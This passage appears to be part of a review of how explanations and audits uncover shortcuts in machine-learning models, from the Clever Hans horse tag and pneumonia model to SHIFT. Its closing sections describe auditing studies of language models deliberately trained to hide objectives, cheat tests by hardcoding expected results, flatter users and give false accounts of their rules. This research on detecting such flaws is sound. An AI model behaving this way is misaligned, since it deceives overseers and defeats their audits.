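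A heat map that highlights the corner of a picture only gives reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the tag there. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested this directly by editing the pictures. (Lapuschkin published the earlier paper under the name Bach.) When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier correctly rejected as a horse until they pasted the tag into the corner. Like Pfungst's experiment with Clever Hans, these edits change one thing and leave the rest alone, so they show that the tag drives the Fisher vector classifier's answer.

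It is less clear how much harm the tag did. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the classifier would probably fail to detect horses in the real world, but the edited pictures are examples and don't give an error rate. The benchmark score is also evidence against such a strong conclusion. Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag. If the classifier had recognised only the tagged fifth and ranked the other horses at random, its average precision would have been far below 80%. It must have had other ways of finding horses, though these may have been shortcuts too.

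It had other bad habits. To measure them, Bach and colleagues used the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects in the photographs, and computed

μ = (average positive score of pixels outside the box) / (average positive score of pixels inside it).

The Fisher vector classifier had an especially high μ for boats and aeroplanes because it recognised boats largely by the water and aeroplanes partly by the sky. A picture of a shipwreck on land gave it strong evidence against "boat", and it labelled the picture "aeroplane".

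### Reviewing heat maps in groups

One person can study a few dozen heat maps with care, but a shortcut may affect only some of the pictures in a category. As the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out, a set of good-looking individual maps can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps before anyone looks at them. The program

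1. computes a heat map for every picture of interest, for example every horse;
2. shrinks the maps to the same small size;
3. compares the maps with one another and groups similar ones by spectral clustering;
4. estimates how many distinct groups there are.

A person then looks at a few maps from each group.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as a network in which similar maps have strong links. It represents the network as a matrix and computes its eigenvalues, which are numbers that reflect how the network is connected. If the maps fall into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. A few stray links between groups raise some of them slightly, so a list that begins 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 suggests four groups. The jump from 0.03 to 0.40 is called the eigengap.

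SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. In one, the scores lay on a horse and rider. In another, they lay on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse shows. The other two groups both came from the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy split the source tag pictures in two because it compares where the scores lie, not what the picture shows there. A person has to recognise that both groups are the same shortcut and decide whether a hurdle is an acceptable reason to predict "horse".

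SpRAy also uncovered a flaw in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network takes only square pictures, so its developers had padded oblong ones by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they earlier checked heat maps for all 20 categories by hand.

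In the earlier inspection, the people reading the maps missed a flaw even though they had helped invent the method, knew about the horse tag, and were looking for similar problems. Nobody knows how many flaws remained after SpRAy, because there is no complete list of the flaws in a real model. Experimenters have to plant flaws themselves to measure how often inspectors miss them.

The 2026 reproducibility study did plant a shortcut, in a collection of handwritten digits. It coloured half the zeros red and left the other digits white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clear groups, one that the model recognised by colour and one that it recognised by shape. This is an easy case, since the shortcut affects half the pictures in the category. A shortcut that affects three pictures in a thousand might not form a visible group. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy in a way that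 may help with small groups. It uses the coordinates computed during spectral clustering to plot each heat map as a point in two dimensions, so that a person can look for unusual, isolated groups of points.

Whether a strategy is a flaw can also depend on what the model is for. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that excelled at a pinball video game by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. Heat maps showed that the network ignored the flippers. This strategy works very well in the video game, but a real pinball machine would detect the nudging and end the turn.

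### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the patient's features. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) But another program in the study, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

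The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had relied on the prediction to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

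The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients, even though it was less accurate.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalised additive model. The data described 14,199 patients by 46 features, and about 11% of the patients had died. If p is the probability of death, the model is

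log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age. Its height shows how much each value of the feature adds to the risk score on the left of the equation. The model's 10 fᵢⱼ terms do the same for pairs of features. A reader can see the whole model in 56 graphs. Unlike a heat map or a LIME explanation, the graphs are the calculation itself, so they are necessarily faithful to the model.

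The additive model lost little or no accuracy by being transparent. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.849 for the best opaque method the researchers ran and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the same dataset, the neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02.

The asthma graph has only two values, "no" and "yes", and it drops below zero at "yes". A clinician who sees this can delete the graph or redraw it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the asthma term is −0.5 and that everything else about a patient adds up to −2.0:

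| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0, deleted | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| +0.5, redrawn | −1.5 | 18.2% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, either edit gets this patient admitted. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the model's average score. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be riskier, because the new graphs, such as those for wheezing and chronic lung disease, could take over part of the misleading pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the remaining graphs can change when correlated features are removed.

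The graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. Caruana (2022) also lists heart disease and obstructed airways. According to the abstract of a Caruana talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody in the 1990s had noticed the problems with chest pain and heart disease, because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. The original inspection kept a dangerous model away from patients, but it missed at least two flaws of the same kind, which went unnoticed for about 20 years.

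Other graphs were harder to judge. The risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may occur because people who have just retired differ in activity, insurance and willingness to seek care. For the second, they suggest that doctors may treat the very old differently, or that the model may be wrong. They acknowledge that these are guesses. People can think of an explanation for almost any bump in a curve, so they can easily mistake a chance bump for a real effect.

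An interpretable model shows how asthma affects its predictions once it also takes 45 other features into account, which a clinician needs to know before correcting it. A table of death rates by medical condition would not show this, although it would have been enough to show that patients with asthma died less often.

Caruana and colleagues did not measure whether the edit changed the model's error. A held-out test couldn't have shown the benefit, because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. The learned graph is right for those patients, so correcting it would probably lower the test score. Caruana's later slides compare two users. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and the unedited model is good for that, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without hospital care.

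The fruit packer could have tested the tray-colour model in the packing hall. The equivalent test of the pneumonia model would be to withhold care from patients with asthma and count the deaths. That would be unethical, which makes the pneumonia model one of the best arguments for inspection. Without such a test, the size of the benefit rests on medical judgement rather than measurement.

### Penalising attention to the wrong features

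A neural network has no asthma graph to delete. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead changed what the network is trained to do. Someone first marks the parts of each training example that should not matter. Write Aₙ_d = 1 if feature d of example n is off limits, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d · ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

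The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to category k, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that category. The middle term, which is new, grows when a small change to a forbidden feature would change the network's probabilities. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θᵢ. If a developer marks the trays in the apple photographs as forbidden, a network that relies on tray colour has a high loss even when all its answers are right, so training pushes it to rely on the skin of the fruit instead.

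The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers normally pick the setting that scores best on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, the best score would come from using no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If it is much higher, the penalty outweighs getting the right answers during training, and the network does no better than guessing.

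They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test pictures. A network penalised for using the squares did as well as one trained on normal digits, which scored 96%. They also added measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that the flower measurements helped to predict the diagnosis. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the test records lacked the flower measurements. The penalised network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

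Nobody inspected anything in these tests. The experimenters had created the shortcuts and marked them exactly. Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for when nobody knows what to mark. The program trains a network, forbids the features it relied on most, trains another, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the networks. In a test on the digits, again without an expert, the second network already avoided the grey squares, but the last ones began to use them again in some cases.

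### Correcting explanations during training

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, made the marking interactive. The program picks an example, predicts its label and shows a LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user says so, and the program adds copies of the example with the irrelevant part randomised and the label unchanged. For the apple packer, these would be pictures of the same bruised apple on trays of random colours. With enough copies, tray colour no longer predicts the label. This works for any kind of model because it changes only the data.

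*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer, Teso, Kersting and colleagues, 2020) addressed shortcuts that nobody had planted. One was the PASCAL source tag, which a neural network had learned to use when it was trained on images of horses and four other categories. The other came from photographs of sugar beet leaf discs, some healthy and some that biologists had infected with leaf spot disease. The biologists used a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A network told healthy and infected leaves apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed too high because about half the infected samples had no visible symptoms. Heat maps showed that for infected leaves the network relied on the agar, the gel on which the discs lay.

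A plant biologist examined the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was never an acceptable reason for a prediction. The researchers used this rule to make a mask for every picture and retrained the network with a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues.

| Experiment | Who identified the shortcut | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy with the shortcut removed or randomised |
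|---|---|---|---|
| Teso and Kersting, clothing pictures with decoy squares | Simulated user | 97% → 92–93% (training pictures) | 48% → 82–85% |
| Schramowski and colleagues, horses and four other categories | Experimenters | 78% → 73% | – |
| Schramowski and colleagues, beet leaves | Plant biologist | 99% → 95% | 81% → 87%, or 50% → 82% |

Like the cleaned newsgroup classifiers, the repaired models do worse where the shortcut still works and better where it doesn't. The evidence that the horse repair worked is that the heat maps no longer highlight the tag. The five-point drop may come from losing a shortcut that works on the benchmark, or the penalty may have damaged the network in other ways. Testing the classifier on untagged horses would help distinguish these explanations.

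The beet leaves are the most convincing case, because the flaw was real and a subject expert judged it. But the researchers had no photographs without the shortcut, so they made some by painting over the agar in the test pictures. The repair gained 6 points when they filled the agar with the average value of the background, and 32 when they used the average of the whole picture. Neither kind of picture would occur in a beet field, so the size of the real gain is unknown. The repair was less successful on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, where no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

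Once the biologist had stated her rule, another, simpler repair was to cut the leaves out of the photographs before training. The heat maps were valuable because they showed that the rule was needed.

Teso and Kersting's simulated user was much more capable than a real one, because it found the decoy square in every training picture and never marked anything by mistake. The jump from 48% to 85% therefore measures what perfect corrections can achieve. Real people took part only in a separate survey, in which 17 students watched a simulated program learn a simple rule about black-and-white squares. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when the same predictions came with correct explanations, and fell to 12% when the explanations were wrong. The students noticed when the program's reasons were bad, at least in pictures of nine squares when they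 had been told the right rule in advance, but they were not asked to correct the program.

### Editing a network's internal activity

Some repairs leave the training data alone and change the network's internal activity. One approach, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* applied to image classifiers, starts from pictures with and without the artifact. The activity of a layer is a list of numbers h, and a tag in the corner tends to shift that list in a consistent direction v. The repair removes the shift:

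h′ = h − ((h − z)·v) v,

where v has length 1 and z is the average activity for clean pictures. If h = (5, 2), z = (1, 3) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (1, 2). The component that registers the tag returns to its normal value, and the other component stays as it was. The repair also removes any legitimate use that the network makes of v.

Someone must already have found the artifact to collect those pictures. SHIFT, the method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* that cleaned a classifier of professors' and nurses' biographies, doesn't require this. It uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activity x of a language model as

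x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current text, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero for any one text.

The program next looks for the features that matter to the classifier by estimating how much setting each one to zero would change the model's loss m. Running the model again for each of tens of thousands of features would take too long, so the program uses the derivative to estimate the change as −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's strength. If a feature has strength 2 and the derivative is −0.3, setting the feature to zero would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier depends on it. The published experiment averaged derivatives over ten steps for greater accuracy. The researchers used this calculation to select the 67 features that they read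 and judged.

The improvement in average accuracy hid an even larger one. The researchers also computed accuracy separately for male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and reported the worst of the four. As a further check, they measured how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation:

| | Accuracy in the worst group | Match with gender |
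|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| After SHIFT | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The features that people chose by reading worked better for the worst-performing group than the same number chosen by a program with access to balanced labels. This is good evidence that human judgement helped, although these people had developed the method and knew what to look for.

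The developers had in mind a larger problem than biographies, which arises when companies train language models on the approval of human raters. An answer that merely wins approval may get the same reward as a good one. No labelled example would then distinguish the two, so people would have to repair the model using what they can recognise inside it.

How much inspectors can recognise depends on the units they are given. The developers also tried SHIFT on individual neurons, but could make sense of almost none of them and gave up. The sparse features were readable, but the experiment used a very small language model, Pythia-70M, and the autoencoders left between 1% and 15% of the variation in its activity unexplained. If part of a shortcut lies in that unexplained variation, the inspector sees an influential error term but can't interpret it, and so can't judge whether the model should use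 it.

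## Searching for planted flaws without being told what they are

In the earlier experiments with planted flaws, the flaw was either easy to see, like the snow behind the wolves, or familiar to the people who repaired it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set a harder task. They imagined an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the image, but the engineer doesn't know this and has only explanations to help her find out.

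### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Their networks sorted X-rays of hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. To make a flawed network, they added an artifact to the training images of one category, such as every X-ray of a hand from before puberty. The artifact was a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background.

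A network trained on such images might still ignore the artifact, so they measured how much it relied on it. They took images without the artifact that the network did not assign to the chosen category c, added the artifact, and counted how many switched to c:

spurious score = P( f(x with artifact) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c ).

If the tag moves 180 of 200 older hands into the pre-puberty group, the score is 0.90. A network counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every artifact and category. Lapuschkin and colleagues had run the same kind of test on single pictures, pasting the source tag onto one of a sports car.

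To compare heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. They computed three measures:

- The known-flaw measure compares a flawed network's map of an image that contains the artifact with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. A high value is good.
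- The cause-for-concern measure compares a flawed network's map with a sound network's map on images without the artifact. A high value is bad, because an inspector who has only such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure compares a sound network's map with a flawed network's map on images with the artifact. A high value is bad, because the sound network looks as if it relied on the artifact too.

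Three of the four attribution methods gave similar results on the hand X-rays: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients (which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one). The fourth, guided backpropagation, keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. Earlier work had found that its maps barely depend on what the network's upper layers have learned.

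| Hand X-rays | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

An inspector can use the maps to confirm a suspicion about the tag, but mostly not about the blur. The maps also produce false alarms, which matter just as much. Adebayo and colleagues took maps of tagged hands from a network without a planted flaw and compared them with the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. The similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61, even though adding the tag changed that network's answer less than one time in ten. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence that the network relies on it.

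The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. On the experimenters' scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the flawed and sound networks produced visibly different maps even of ordinary hands. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag. They may well be right, since two sound networks with different random starting points can also produce different maps, and an inspector would not know which differences matter. But none of the three measures compares two sound networks, so the values alone don't establish that conclusion.

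They also tested two explanations that are not heat maps. The first, a concept score, starts with a person who collects images of something nameable, such as a wrist. The program finds the direction v in the network's internal activity h that separates these images from others, and then computes

∇f_c(h) · v,

which is how fast the score for category c rises as the activity moves in that direction. Concept scores exposed the tag and the stripes when the experimenters tested for them by name, but not the blur. The scores for the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine looked the same in flawed and sound networks. A person who does not suspect a hospital tag has no reason to collect pictures of hospital tags, so the method would not have helped the engineer.

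The second ranks the training images by their influence on the network's loss for the case being inspected. For a tagged hand, a flawed network's ranking had more tagged images near the top, which is a useful clue if the inspector happens to pick one. However, flawed networks scored better than sound ones on a standard quality check, which counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same category as the case.

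The horse classifier is a counterexample to the broadest version of the conclusion. Bach and colleagues used heat maps to find the source tag without knowing about it beforehand, because enough of the horse pictures had the tag that it appeared in the maps they looked at. The cause-for-concern measure applies when an inspector never sees an affected image. For a visible artifact, finding an affected image may matter more than knowing about the artifact beforehand. For a blur, seeing an affected image and correctly suspecting the blur were still not enough to identify the flaw.

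### Would you deploy this model?

Similarity scores can't show what people would make of the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The group included 51 researchers and practitioners, and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. Participants assessed classifiers of dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend each for deployment. The experimenters told a random half that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other half nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, concept scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

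| | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, flawed model | Informed, sound model | Informed, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike the wolf study, this design includes a group without explanations and a sound model for comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for uninformed participants, because none led those participants to reject the flawed model. Only informed participants who saw concept scores rated it below the middle of the scale.

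The same table also supports a reading more favorable to explanations. Uninformed participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model as highly as the sound one. Those with heat maps or concept scores rated it a point lower, so the explanations helped them tell the two apart. Influential training images did not, because they lowered the median rating for both models to 3. A developer who acted on those lower ratings would reject good models along with bad ones.

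Whether a rating of 3 helps catch a flaw depends on what a company does with it. An undecided reviewer might order more tests, which could expose the flaw, but the reviewer's doubt makes no difference if the company ships every model that nobody vetoes. The study didn't test what happens after a rating, since participants only gave ratings and reasons.

The differences are also small for a measure as coarse as a median rating. If 100 ratings change from 51 fours and 49 threes to 49 fours and 51 threes, the median drops by a whole point, although only two people changed their rating. In the table, informed participants without explanations preferred the flawed model, 4 to 3, for no apparent reason, so it would be a mistake to read too much into a one-point difference.

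### Information that people cannot see

Later the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that structural similarity is a poor way to judge explanations. They computed it for heat maps of pure random noise. On the known-flaw measure the noise scored 0.965, against 1.000 for a perfect explanation. (In Adebayo and colleagues' own check, two images of random noise had a similarity near zero, so the problem depends on the images and on how the noise is made.)

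Their alternative is to ask how well a second program can tell flawed networks from sound ones by looking at the explanations. For each artifact, they

1. trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones, from different random starting points;
2. used explanations from 70 of each to train a classifier that answers "flawed" or "sound";
3. tested that classifier on explanations from the other 30 of each.

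The classifier's accuracy is the explainer divergence score. Guessing gives 50%, whatever the type of explanation, so heat maps and concept scores become comparable. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier,

loss = 1 − D(flawed, sound),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. It is 0 if flawed and sound networks produce explanations with the same distribution, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

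They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, and a square, a stripe or noise as the artifact:

| Type of explanation | Accuracy on dSprites (flat shapes) | Accuracy on 3dshapes (shapes in a room) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier identified the flawed networks at least 98% of the time from heat maps of images that lacked the artifact and came from categories unrelated to it. A person sees nothing suspicious in the same maps.

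This weakens the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown flaw, but not the finding that people fail to notice it. The classifier also had a large advantage over the engineer with the knee X-rays. It learned from 140 networks labeled as flawed or not, and all the flawed ones had the same artifact as the networks in the test. An engineer who had such a collection would already know the flaw. The experiment would have resembled a real audit more closely if the classifier had been trained on networks with squares and stripes and then tested on networks with noise.

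### Data scientists with everyday tools

Data scientists mostly work with tables of numbers, not images, and the flaws in their models usually come from careless data handling. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then planted those problems in a table of American census data from 1994. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one flaw, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a carelessly written program might do to fill in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

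Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model in person. Six had a generalised additive model with its graphs, the type of model that Caruana, who also co-authored this study, had used for pneumonia. Five had SHAP, an attribution method that divides each prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for sharing credit fairly. The experimenters asked about each problem area in turn and counted a problem as found if the participant showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests.

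| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but this overstates their performance because they could recognise the last two from the questions themselves. One question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and the other asked how to improve the model based on 20 mistakes. Participants noticed the four problems that the experimenters had hidden in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44 (25%), even though each question named the affected feature.

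They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The graph was accurate and the participant read it correctly, but took the spike as a fact about incomes instead of a sign of damaged data. A reader could make the same mistake with the jumps in the pneumonia graphs.

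Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience to test how closely users look at explanations. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names in the charts so that the least important features appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did, and few in either group wrote down any suspicion. Across all groups, about two thirds gave the model a favourable rating. For each chart, at most 6% could accurately say what the scores meant.

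More encouragingly, people in the survey read the transparent model's graphs more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts better and gave lower deployment ratings. Neither part of the study had a group without explanations, so the study can't show whether the tools helped or harmed. A plain histogram of ages might have revealed the spike at 38 to more people than either tool did.

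### Language models that hide a flaw

Language models allow a stricter test because developers can train a model to conceal its flaw. In an auditing game, one team plants an objective or a habit in a model and another team tries to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such a game with researchers. The model had learned to pursue high scores in training by illegitimate means and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

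Success by three of four teams is impressive for an unknown flaw, but with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Teams also can't play again once they know the answer, so the same team can't be tested both with and without a given tool. AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent solved the same game in 13% of its attempts. The agents tended to fixate on an early idea. When a program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

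Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. It is sensible to use an explanation to choose what to test, then rely on the test for the conclusion. But the developers had used this game to build and tune their agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

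### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* tested many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was flattering users, another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

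An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the searching. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts written by a second AI | 58.0% |
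| The model writes the user's next message, with prompts written by a second AI | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer that the agent has begun, with prompts written by a second AI | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that probes models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

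The three best tools get the model to reveal its flaws through its behavior, as the fruit packer's test on the white belt did, rather than explaining the model as a heat map tries to. Tools that look inside the model raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the models had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made almost no difference when the models had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

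Sparse autoencoders, which SHIFT used to clean up its biography classifier, gave little benefit overall but made a large difference in one case. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, after seeing features about regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. *AuditBench* found activation oracles useful for 8 of the 14 behaviours, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites later work in which they gave auditing agents no clear gain.

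A tool can also reveal the flaw without the agent recognising it. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Tools could also distract the agent. Honesty steering made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent discovers with it the tool-to-agent gap. Cardozo and colleagues found the same loss between explanations and people. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025.

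### When asking the model is enough

A tool that inspects a model's internals may seem to help only because the auditor did not ask the model the right questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding how honestly each model would explain itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false one, and a third were not trained to explain themselves.

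An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in the remaining cases. In some conditions, the agent also saw the output of one tool. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave false explanations or none, gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and two other internal methods gave no reliable benefit. An analysis of the scores suggests that gradients helped more because they tracked which facts drove the decision, while the other tools mainly reflected which facts were present in the input.

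Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here, I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the ten decisions, the model's own explanation and the new case. If the tool only repeats the model's explanation, I is zero and so is the gain. For a gain of 5 points, I must be at least 0.005 nats, which is less than 1% of the information in a fair coin toss. The limit applies to an auditor who makes the best possible use of the available information, so a real auditor can still gain from a redundant tool that makes the evidence easier to use.

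Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measured how much of the available information an auditor actually extracts. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor read a prompt and the text that one of the two models had produced in reply, and judged whether that model was the toxic one. Explanations listed the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, with a description of each in words:

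| Features shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 5 |

The experiment is part of a more general framework for valuing explanations. Guo and colleagues used it to calculate that three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so an ideal auditor would have gained little from the fourth and fifth. The actual auditor was the language model Qwen3-14B, which they used to simulate human judgement. It kept improving with the extra features but stayed well below the ideal. Its gain of 4 points came after they had told it to look for toxicity.

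### Planted flaws and natural ones

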